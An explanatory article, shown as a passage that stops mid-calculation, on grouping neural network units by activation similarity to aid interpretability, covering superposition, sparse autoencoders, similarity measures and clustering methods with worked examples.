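# Grouping the units of a neural network by their activations: does it make features more interpretable, and how is the claim tested?

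## What the claim says and what would make it true

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before it and passes one number on. Training adjusts the connections between units until the network performs its task, such as naming the object in a photograph, but nobody decides what a particular unit will do. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. One approach is to run many inputs through the network, record how every unit responds, and group units that respond alike, without using labels to guide the grouping. Researchers have claimed that such groups are easier to understand than single units, and some have changed the training process so that clearer groups form.

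That claim combines several statements, and a writer can easily present evidence for one as if it supported the others. Separating them requires a few terms.

### The activation matrix

A unit here means either a hidden neuron, which sits between the network's input and output, or a filter in a convolutional layer of an image network. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for one input. The activation matrix contains the activations of all the units for all the inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. The invented example below has eight images and six units. Real matrices can have many thousands of columns and millions of rows.

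| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Poodle | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tabby cat | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Siamese cat | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Sports car | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Van | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Daisy | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
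| Sunflower | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The columns for units 1 and 3 nearly match (a correlation of 0.97) because both units respond to dogs and little else. The same is true of units 2 and 5 for vehicles (0.96). Unit 4 responds to flowers and has no partner, and unit 6 doesn't fit neatly into a group. Clustering the columns therefore gives a dog group, a vehicle group and some leftover units. Clustering the rows uses the same numbers but pairs the images by subject (dogs, cats, vehicles and flowers), so it doesn't show which units belong together.

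*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) clusters images rather than units. The method takes one layer of a trained image network, averages each filter's output over the picture to remove the effect of position, and scales each unit by its largest activation. It then clusters the images with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that determines the number of clusters itself. In a late layer of ResNet50 V2, one cluster contained pictures of people holding fish. This usefully revealed a quirk of the training photographs, since almost all those labelled "tench" show a person holding the fish. In an informal test, eight machine-learning practitioners gave the clusters similar names, but they were naming sets of images, not groups of units. Bäuerle and colleagues contrast their method with *NeuroCartography* (2021), a visualisation system that clusters units, such as those that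 detect the faces of different dog breeds.

A claim about groups of units is a claim about the columns of the activation matrix, whose rows are inputs. Grouping units is easy to confuse with grouping inputs because some papers put the units in rows, and some group units and inputs at once. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does both, pairing each group of units with a group of texts that activates it. The safest check is to see whether units, inputs or both have group labels at the end.

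### Why anyone groups units

One reason to group units is that language models have too many to examine one at a time. InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier used in much early interpretability work, has around 10,000 units, which a determined team could go through individually. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has 14,336 in each layer and about 459,000 in all. Even the units that matter for a single prediction are too many to go through by hand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many of its most active units a model must keep for each token (a word or a piece of one) so that its prediction error rises by no more than 2.9%. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000.

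Several units also often share one function. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six units, spread over six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that together promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing all six distorts the prediction on most prompts that end in "an". Someone who tested these units one at a time could conclude that none of them matters, which is one of the best arguments for looking at groups.

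The reverse problem is that one unit can respond to several things that look unrelated to a person. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual reference for the idea is *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues.

Researchers disagree about how common such units are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of units were interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or the negative side of a unit's range) have one main job. In *Returning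 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates a unit and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each unit has a single role, since a unit can contribute unrelated concepts on different texts. Results from vision models are more mixed. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that as models grow, units with a counterpart in a second model become more specialised, while the remaining units become more polysemantic.

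Some of this disagreement is about what counts as one meaning. A unit that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money can be counted as detecting two meanings or one spelling. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that 67.3% of the units that detect particular word forms in GPT-2, an older language model, do not distinguish between the word's senses. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues note more generally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that the label "polysemantic" can depend on what one treats as a single concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a concept that is important in a model may have no natural human description.

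Grouping helps less when a unit is polysemantic than when several units share a job. Unit 6 in the table responds to cats and to vehicles. A method that puts every unit in exactly one group will probably put it with units 2 and 5, with which it correlates at 0.43 and 0.52, and its response to cats then becomes noise in a vehicle group. Shilov and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own method. A group can still narrow down what a polysemantic unit is responding to. When unit 6 is active, the picture shows a vehicle if unit 2 is also active and a cat if it is not. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) offers the analogy of letters and words: the alphabet is a complete basis for English, but one learns far more from seeing which letters commonly occur together.

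### An early example: TreeView

*TreeView* (Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2016) also builds on the idea that different units can capture the same aspect of the data. It clusters a layer's units into K "factors", each a set of units with similar activations across the training set. Within each factor it then clusters the inputs, so every input receives K labels, one per factor. A random forest (a standard prediction method that averages many decision trees) learns to predict each label from the raw input, and a single decision tree learns to reproduce the network's classification from the K labels alone. An analyst can follow that tree to see how the labels rule out wrong answers, one factor at a time.

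The demonstration was small, using 2,310 patches of outdoor photographs in seven categories and a network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 units. In Thiagarajan and colleagues' example, one factor immediately ruled out grass, path, sky and window, and ruling out cement took three more factors. The network reached 96% accuracy, and the tree built on the factors reached 94%.

Those two figures show that the factor labels retain nearly all the information needed for the classification. They are weak evidence that the factors are real groups, because a random split of the same units would probably retain much of it too. Thiagarajan and colleagues did not try a random split, and they did not ask any analyst to use the tree. The idea is sensible and the pictures are readable, but the paper does not test most of what a reader would want to know about the groups.

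### Four claims in one

When someone reports that grouping units makes a network more interpretable, the report may contain any of these:

- The groups exist, in the sense that units resemble each other within groups more than chance would produce.
- People understand the groups better than they understand single units.
- The network relies on the groups to produce its outputs.
- A regulariser, meaning an extra term in the training loss, strengthens the groups at a tolerable cost in accuracy.

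A clustering algorithm's output is poor evidence that groups exist. K-means, the most common clustering method, returns ten groups when set to find ten, whether its input is random numbers or data from a trained network. Yu and colleagues moved units and texts between groups to raise the average activation inside each matched pair while keeping the sizes balanced. They then plotted the averages as a heatmap, saw a bright diagonal, and called it "clear visual evidence" of separate modules. The same procedure would also produce a diagonal from random numbers, though a fainter one. Their algorithm did beat five other clustering methods on the quantity it maximises, but comparing methods cannot show whether real groups exist. That requires a null comparison, which is the same measurement made where there is no real group structure. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons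 of AI Interpretability* that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random, untrained connections.

Testing the claim requires a definition of understanding that a person could fail to meet, such as success at a prediction task. The person sees a description of a unit, or a sample of inputs that activate it strongly, and then predicts which new inputs will activate it. The more accurate the predictions are compared with guessing, the more interpretable the unit is. A group has many activations per input, but the task requires a single number, so the activations must be combined. Yu and colleagues take the mean over the group's units, which is natural but can hide differences between them. The claim is then that a group scores higher than single units do on the same kind of inputs.

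Researchers already run versions of this test on single units, mostly with an AI model instead of a person. Tigges and colleagues gave a judge model a written description of a unit in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether the unit would fire on a passage. But it only had to tell passages that activate the unit from random text, and a description as loose as "place names" can do well at that. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, the judge is GPT-5.4, which sees the 20 images that activate a unit most and must pick out which other images will activate it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran psychophysics experiments with human subjects to compare single units with the learned features that tools such as sparse autoencoders extract. Asking people to name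 a group is a much weaker test than any of these, because almost any set of pictures suggests a name. Bäuerle and colleagues concede that even a name everyone agrees on may not reflect what the model responds to.

Reliance is causal, so similarity between units cannot establish it. *NeurFlow* (2025), a method for image networks, assumes that a model processes visual features "at the level of neuron groups", and it groups units that capture similar visual features. But two units can respond to the same thing while the later layers use only one of them. The direct test is ablation, which means switching the group off and seeing what changes. Shilov and colleagues did this at scale. Their groups accounted for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction on 10.3% of new prompts, against 3% for a random baseline, which is decent evidence for both existence and reliance. The result does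 not settle understanding. A language model wrote the labels for the groups, and Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

Testing the training claim requires networks that differ only in the regulariser, with several seeds of each, because training from different random starting points gives different networks. It also requires a measure of success other than the regulariser, because a penalty on dissimilar activations will predictably make them less dissimilar. The acceptable loss in performance depends on the use. Losing a percentage point of accuracy matters much more in an app that reads X-rays than in one that sorts holiday photographs.

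An invented case shows that people can find a group of similar units easy to interpret even though the network barely uses it, and hard to interpret even though the network relies on it. Suppose a network identifies breeds in pet photographs with 91% accuracy, and clustering finds twelve units that all respond to lawns. Their activations agree far more than they would in shuffled data. After seeing a few example photographs, volunteers correctly predict the group's response to new ones 95% of the time, against 75% for a typical single unit. Yet switching off all twelve units leaves accuracy at 91%, because the later layers give lawns almost no weight. Retraining with a regulariser makes the lawn units more alike and raises the volunteers' score to 97%, but it lowers the network's accuracy by half a point, and the network still does not use those units. Removing a different group of nine units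 cuts accuracy on terriers from 88% to 41%, but volunteers predict that group's responses no better than chance.

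## Choosing what to group: single units or learned directions

Grouping units makes sense only if single units are the right things to group. Many researchers doubt that they are, because a network may store more features than it has units. Each feature would then be a pattern across several units, and each unit would take part in several features, so sorting the units could not separate the features. The alternative is to find the patterns first, then group them if there are too many.

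### Superposition

A layer's activations for one input are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A feature can correspond to a direction in that space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of units. The simplest direction involves only one unit. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call it superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

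Suppose a layer has two units and represents three features. A dog sets the activations to (1, 0), a car to (0, 1) and a flower to (0.7, 0.7). A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the feature's weight for that unit and adding the results.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dog reading | Car reading | Flower reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
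| Car | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Flower | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Dog beside a car | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The unwanted readings of 0.7 are interference. The later layer can remove them by treating anything below 0.8 as absent, which gives the right answer for the first three pictures. In the fourth it detects a flower that isn't there. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together.

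Keeping the two units separate gives one group that responds to dogs and flowers and another that responds to cars and flowers. Merging them gives one group that responds to all three subjects. Neither choice produces a group specific to flowers, even though the layer represents flowers. The units correlate at −0.90 over the three single-subject pictures, so a clustering method would separate them and miss that they jointly represent flowers.

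Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Real layers have room for far more features, because a space with many dimensions holds an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, which barely interfere with each other.

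Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how far these results carry over to real networks. They also described an opposing pressure for features to line up with units during training, which arises because many layers apply their activation function to each unit separately.

Cammarata and Olah found the best-known real example of superposition in InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to move into a set of unrelated dog units. Cammarata now thinks this was a mistake, arguing that no later unit extracts that combination. Cammarata also retrained an improved InceptionV1 at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. The smaller versions had units for broad categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict. The essay presents its view as a working hypothesis, and this evidence comes from one family of image networks.

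### An early test in an image network

If superposition is common, some directions that mix several units should make more sense to people than the units do. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, using an automated interpretability index. The index measures how alike the five images that excite a direction most look, by averaging the similarity of every pair. The main similarity measure, LPIPS, compares how a separate, pretrained image network responds to two images.

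Klindt and colleagues checked the measure against an existing experiment, in which people saw nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine that barely do, then chose which of two new images would also excite it. A program that made the same choice using LPIPS agreed with people moderately well, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This agreement held only in early layers, so they did their main analysis in an early 256-unit layer of a ResNet50.

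There they compared single units with directions learned by several methods. K-means did best, with a mean index of −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder (a method explained below). Both beat single units. Higher is better on this index, but its scale is arbitrary.

Klindt and colleagues ran k-means on the rows of the activation matrix (the images) and used the centre of each cluster as a direction, so this result is not evidence about groups of units. They could ask for 512 clusters with only 256 units. Some of the advantage probably comes from the method itself, since the images closest to a cluster's centre already have similar activations.

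The gap between units and k-means directions also appeared in the study's own control, an untrained network, so it is weak evidence that training had stored features in superposition. Training did change what the directions captured. Colour best predicted the responses of the untrained network, while object category best predicted those of the trained one.

Klindt and colleagues came closer to testing groups when they standardised the activations of pairs of units, summed each pair, and compared the index of the sum with that of the better unit. Most pairs scored worse than their better member, though a good fraction scored higher. Correlated pairs gained slightly more on average, but some uncorrelated pairs also produced a very coherent set of images. Units that already scored well had the least to gain. This suggests that similar activations are only a rough guide to which units belong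 together. The showcase pairs should be interpreted with some caution, because 256 units make 32,640 pairs and the best of so many will look good partly by luck.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Most later work on language models uses a sparse autoencoder to learn directions. This is a small second network trained on recorded activations. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a longer list of feature values, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations by multiplying each value by a fixed vector, one per feature, and adding the results. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. For the two-unit layer above, the ideal decoder vectors would be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and a picture of a flower would activate only the third feature. Researchers call the set of features a dictionary. An early dictionary had more than 4,000 features for a layer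 of 512 units, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

A transcoder has similar parts to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of an MLP block (the part of a language model's layer that contains the hidden units) from the block's input. It therefore approximates the computation the block performs, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model.

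These tools became popular partly because single units seemed impossible to interpret. Cammarata recalls that in a small one-layer language model, the median unit scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. But the tools' reconstructions are never perfect, so they leave some error unexplained, and they can split one concept among several features.

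### Clustering the features of a dictionary

Thousands of dictionary features are as hard to interpret one at a time as the units in a layer, so researchers have started clustering dictionary features too. One informal project applied HDBSCAN to features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It compared their decoder vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. This comparison doesn't use activations, so two features count as similar if their decoder vectors point in similar directions, even if the features respond to different texts.

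HDBSCAN leaves out items that fit no cluster, and here it left out most of the features. In Gemma it discarded more than 90% of them in every layer. In GPT-2 it discarded about 65% in one layer and more in the others. Some of the clusters it found are appealing. One has 17 features for compass directions, including "northern" and "southern", and another has five features for different uses of the word "side".

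The researchers reported that clusters were more interpretable than individual features, but they didn't measure this. They selected some clusters and read them beside AI-written labels for the individual features. They did not compare the clusters with random sets of features or test whether anyone could predict what would activate a cluster. A feature for "northern" is already easy to understand, and grouping it with features for other compass words gives a broader label without making it clearer. The project's better example is a cluster of 11 features that seemed unconnected until the researchers looked at them together. People are good at finding themes, though, so this example most needs comparison with a random set. The project shows that some decoder vectors form sensible families, but it does not establish whether the families are easier to understand than the individual features.

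### The recent case for units

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons put units at an unfair disadvantage because they used the outputs of an MLP block, where the units have already been mixed together. The paper instead uses the activations of the hidden units themselves.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, with sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like" and not "likes". For each of four sentence types they used 300 pairs of examples to rank units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, and tested the result on 40 more pairs. They kept the top-ranked units and set all the others to their average activations. Their faithfulness score is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that survives:

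faithfulness = (preference with only the kept units − preference with none) / (preference of the full model − preference with none)

About 200 units gave a score close to 1. Switching to hidden units made the necessary set about 100 times smaller, and a better ranking method closed the remaining gap between hidden units and sparse autoencoders. So a compact causal account of this task does not require a learned dictionary. However, the task is very simple, and a short list of important units can still be hard to understand.

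In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The ranking picked out 257 units, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. The groups are useful, which makes grouping units look more worthwhile. But the researchers selected and sorted the units by hand, using the descriptions, so the experiment does not show that a clustering method would find these groups. They say that realistic circuits still contain too many units for a person to read easily, and they call for principled ways to cluster them.

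In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to see what transcoders add to the units they replace. They counted the positive and negative sides of each unit separately because the two sides respond to different inputs. They looked for transcoder features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single unit.

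Many features were near-copies of units. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, near-copies made up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of all feature activations. In the 1B version, the figures were 6% and 58%. Early layers had few near-copies.

The near-copies were also the more reliable part of the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seed and counted the features that appeared in both. Near-copies of units made up 78% of these recurring features in the smallest dictionaries and 48% in the largest. The largest dictionaries had about a million features, but only about 22,000 recurred. Much of a large dictionary therefore depends on the seed, and clusters built from seed-dependent features may not reappear after retraining.

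Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran language models with only the strongest unit activations in each layer, plus a trained linear correction. The predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although transcoders reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately. But the correction was trained partly to preserve the predictions, and in Gemma 3 4B the units did worse without it.

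Transcoder features were clearly better than single units at capturing rare, specific features. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase. For units, the figure was close to zero, though it reached 20.1% for units in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. In the layer examined, Gemma 3 4B had no unit for "red" and used three polysemantic units instead, while the transcoder had cleaner "red" features that each combined two to four units.

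Both results fit the two-unit example. A reading above 0.8 on unit 1 always means a dog, and only weaker activations are ambiguous. Flowers have no unit of their own, so looking at strong activations one unit at a time will miss them. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern in a test with a judge model. Units were about as coherent as transcoder features at their strongest activations but less coherent across their full range.

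Tigges and colleagues make the broadest case for single units. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in the chosen experts for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also used written descriptions of units to predict their strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing a unit. This test is harder than their test against random text because it requires using the description to predict both when the unit fires and how strongly.

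The 92.2% figure needs correcting because it leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active units. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the units' apparent selectivity came from the router, which decides which tokens each expert receives. Grouping the same tokens with k-means made the units look almost as selective. Nobody has yet reported that check for the model Tigges and colleagues used.

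### When each choice is better

Units are the better starting point for the later layers of recent language models, especially when the aim is to explain what the network itself does. They need no extra training, and they stay the same when someone retrains a dictionary. Shilov and colleagues found groups of units in Llama-3.1-8B, which anyone can switch off directly. Units are also good enough for some practical work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected units steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The same units generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

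Learned directions are better than single units for early layers, for rare and specific features such as particular phrases, and for features like "red", whose clean signal is a mixture of several units. Anyone clustering learned directions should train the dictionary at least twice and keep the features that recur. When clustering the units of a recent language model, each unit's positive and negative activations should go in separate columns of the activation matrix, because a single column treats two different responses as one.

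## Measuring how alike two units are and sorting them into groups

To group units, researchers first use a similarity measure to score how alike each pair is, then use a clustering method to sort the units into groups based on those scores. Each step involves several choices, some of them software defaults that are easy to overlook, and different choices can produce different groups from the same network.

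### Which inputs, and which numbers to record

Two units look different only if they respond differently to some of the inputs. In the earlier table of eight images, unit 6 responds to cats and vehicles, and its correlation with unit 2, a vehicle unit, is 0.43. Without the two cat pictures, the correlation would be 0.96, and any clustering method would group unit 6 with the vehicle units.

The inputs can also make unrelated units look alike. If most photographs of tench show someone holding the fish, a unit for fish and a unit for hands will correlate. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in genetics in *Introduction to correlation networks*, a review covering several sciences. Two genes can appear linked because both respond to temperature and the people sampled live in different climates.

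More data helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) compared units on about 44,000 tokens. Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus roughly half a million chosen to cover material such as computer code and foreign grammar. They still found their groups sensitive to the data. They also recorded activations only at the last token of each prompt, so they would miss a group whose members activate at different positions in the text.

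The next choice is whether to compare units' values before or after the activation function. Many networks pass each unit's weighted sum through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two units have sums of (−3, −1, 2) and (−1, −3, 2) on three inputs. Their correlation is 0.68 before the ReLU and 1 after it. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, used the values before the ReLU, reasoning that a strongly negative value may be a sign that a feature is absent. These values are better for studying what a unit detects. Later layers receive only the values after the ReLU, which are identical for the two units in the example, so those values are better for studying what the rest of the network can use.

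A convolutional filter outputs a map for each image, with one number per position, but most methods need a single number. Bäuerle and colleagues averaged the map, which loses the position, so a filter that responds in the top left corner looks the same as one that responds in the bottom right of the same pictures. Hod and colleagues instead added up the absolute values in the map before the ReLU. A filter with strongly negative values everywhere therefore gets the same high number as one with strongly positive values, although the ReLU would set all the negative values to zero.

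The same issue arises in language models, with tokens in place of positions. Yu and colleagues averaged the absolute value of each unit's activation over a whole text, so two units that fire on different words of the same texts look alike.

### Covariance, correlation and sign

Covariance measures whether two units rise above and fall below their own averages on the same inputs:

covariance = sum over inputs of (unit i − mean of i) × (unit j − mean of j) / (number of inputs − 1)

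Covariance depends on scale. If one unit's activations are ten times larger, so are its covariances with every other unit, and a few highly variable units can dominate the grouping. Pearson correlation removes the effect of scale by dividing the covariance by the two units' standard deviations, which gives a number between −1 and 1. But it also gives a unit that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a great deal. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tried both because there is a reasonable case for each. Covariance reflects the greater influence that large variations have on learning, while correlation keeps a handful of units from determining the score for a whole layer.

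Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Hod and colleagues preferred it because networks are nonlinear, so two related units may not be linearly related. Spearman correlation works badly for units that fire rarely. If two units output small random noise on 998 inputs and fire strongly on the same two others, their Pearson correlation is close to 1, but their Spearman correlation is close to 0 because noise determines almost all the ranks.

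Correlations between real units can be much lower than those in worked examples. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) measured units selected for being informative about semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom. Even so, the average Pearson correlation was about 0.24 for units with the same role and 0.10 for units with different roles.

Many methods then drop the sign of the correlation. NeuroX, a toolkit for analysing the units of language models, uses the absolute correlation by default because two opposite units may represent the same knowledge. This makes sense for finding units that carry duplicate information, but less sense for interpreting a group. A unit that fires for daytime scenes would be grouped with one that fires for night scenes, and their average activation would mean very little. NeuroX also has an alternative version of one function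 that "should give identical results", but this version keeps the sign, so the two can return different groups.

### Counting how often units fire together

If units are inactive on most inputs, a researcher can count how often two units fire on the same input. This count ignores how strongly they fire and requires a threshold for what counts as firing. Two units that each fire often will also often fire together by chance. The table compares four invented pairs of units over 10,000 inputs.

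| Pair | Inputs on which each fires | Both fire | Simple matching | Jaccard | Overlap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two common, unrelated units | 5,000 and 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Two rare, related units | 100 and 100 | 60 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two rare units that never coincide | 100 and 100 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| A common and a rare unit | 5,000 and 100 | 90 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

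Simple matching is the share of inputs on which both units fire or both stay silent, so any two rare units look nearly identical. Jaccard similarity divides the number of inputs on which both units fire by the number on which at least one fires. It gives the unrelated common pair a fairly high score of 0.33. (The Dice score is a variant that always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard.) The overlap coefficient divides the number of joint firings by the rarer unit's total, so it is high when the rarer unit fires mostly on inputs where the other also fires. Phi is the Pearson correlation of the two yes/no columns, and it is the only one of these measures that is about zero whenever two units fire together as often as they would by chance.

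Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared all five measures on about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B. They counted two features as co-occurring if both fired in the same block of 256 tokens, then clustered the features using each measure. The measures produced different groups, although all of them produced one for code and mathematics. Phi's groups best matched the directions of the features' decoder vectors. This agreement between two descriptions of the features is a point in phi's favour, but it doesn't show that phi's groups are easier to understand.

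Shilov and colleagues counted a unit as present on a prompt if a gradient-based score ranked it among the five most influential in its layer. To correct for units that are present on many prompts, they used a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the number of times two units appear together is above the number expected by chance. They kept a pair only if the two units appeared together at least five times with a z-score of at least 8.

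A z-score measures how surprising a coincidence is, not how strong the relationship is. On the usual definition, it is roughly phi times the square root of the number of inputs. A z-score of 8 therefore corresponds to a phi of 0.08 with 10,000 inputs, like the last pair in the table, but only about 0.0025 with ten million. The cut-off of 8 removes noise but keeps very weak relationships, so most of the selection has to happen in the clustering step.

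### Hierarchical clustering with a cut-off

The same small example can show how each clustering method works. Six units form two groups of three. Any two units have a similarity of 0.8 if they are in the same group and 0.1 if they are not.

Hierarchical clustering starts with every unit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. NeuroX defines the distance between two units as 1 minus their absolute correlation, so here it is 0.2 within a group and 0.9 between groups. It uses average linkage, which means the distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs with one unit from each. Merges happen at a distance of 0.2 until two groups of three remain, and the last merge would happen at 0.9. Merging stops at a cut-off the user picks, and the default of 0.5 leaves the two groups.

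Dalvi and colleagues used this method on BERT, an older language model. Their units were the 9,984 numbers in its layers' output vectors, not the hidden neurons inside the layers. They kept one randomly chosen unit from each group and trained classifiers for language tasks on the units they kept. With a cut-off of 0.7, they could discard 85% of the units without losing accuracy. With a stricter cut-off of 0.3, about 95% of the groups contained only units from the same layer or neighbouring ones.

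A cut-off of 0.7 allows merges at an average correlation as low as 0.3, so the units in a group can differ considerably. The result shows that the classifiers didn't need most of the units, but not that units in the same group are interchangeable in BERT itself.

Using one cut-off for the whole network also treats tight and loose groups unequally. In *Community detection for correlation matrices*, a paper mainly about stock prices, MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013) object that a single cut-off misses groups whose internal correlations are modest but still clearly higher than those with everything else. They add that the tree becomes less reliable at its higher levels, where the groups are larger and rest on weaker correlations.

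### Normalised spectral clustering

Spectral clustering treats the units as points joined by links whose strength is their similarity, and looks for a division that cuts little of the total link strength. Cutting between the two groups of three removes nine links of 0.1, for a total of 0.9. Minimising that total alone often just separates one weakly connected unit from the rest. If a unit's links added up to only 0.5, cutting it off would remove less link strength than separating the real groups.

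Normalised spectral clustering divides the total strength of the links it cuts by the total link strength of each side and adds the two results. A lower score means a better split. Each unit in the example has links of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.9, so each group has 5.7, and the score is 0.9/5.7 + 0.9/5.7 = 0.32. Isolating a single unit would score 1.9/1.9 + 1.9/9.5 = 1.2. The theoretical paper *Consistency of spectral clustering* (2008) recommends the normalised version whenever possible, because its results converge under weaker conditions as the amount of data grows.

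Checking every possible division of the units would take too long, so the algorithm uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links between units. The eigenvectors give each unit a few coordinates that place strongly linked units near each other, and k-means then groups the units by those coordinates.

The user must supply the number of groups. Hod and colleagues used 16 for small image networks and 32 for large ones. They repeated some of the small-network experiments with 8 and 12 groups and found the results robust. A common way to choose the number is to list the matrix's eigenvalues from smallest to largest and count the values before a large jump. The six units give 0, 0.32 and four values of 1.42, so the biggest jump comes after the second value, which suggests two groups. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) warns that this method works well when groups are pronounced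 but is ambiguous when they are noisy or overlap.

### Maximising Q

The modularity score Q compares the similarity inside groups with what each unit's total similarity would lead one to expect. Lange and colleagues first remove the diagonal of the similarity matrix, which contains each unit's similarity to itself. They then calculate

Q = sum over groups of [similarity inside the group / total similarity − (group's total / total similarity)²]

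The group's total is the sum of its units' similarities to all other units, inside and outside the group. Every pair counts twice, once in each direction.

In the six-unit example there are 12 ordered pairs inside the groups, contributing 12 × 0.8 = 9.6. The 18 ordered pairs across groups contribute 18 × 0.1 = 1.8, so the total is 11.4. Each group's units account for half of that total, which makes the expected part 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. So

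Q = 9.6/11.4 − 0.5 = 0.34

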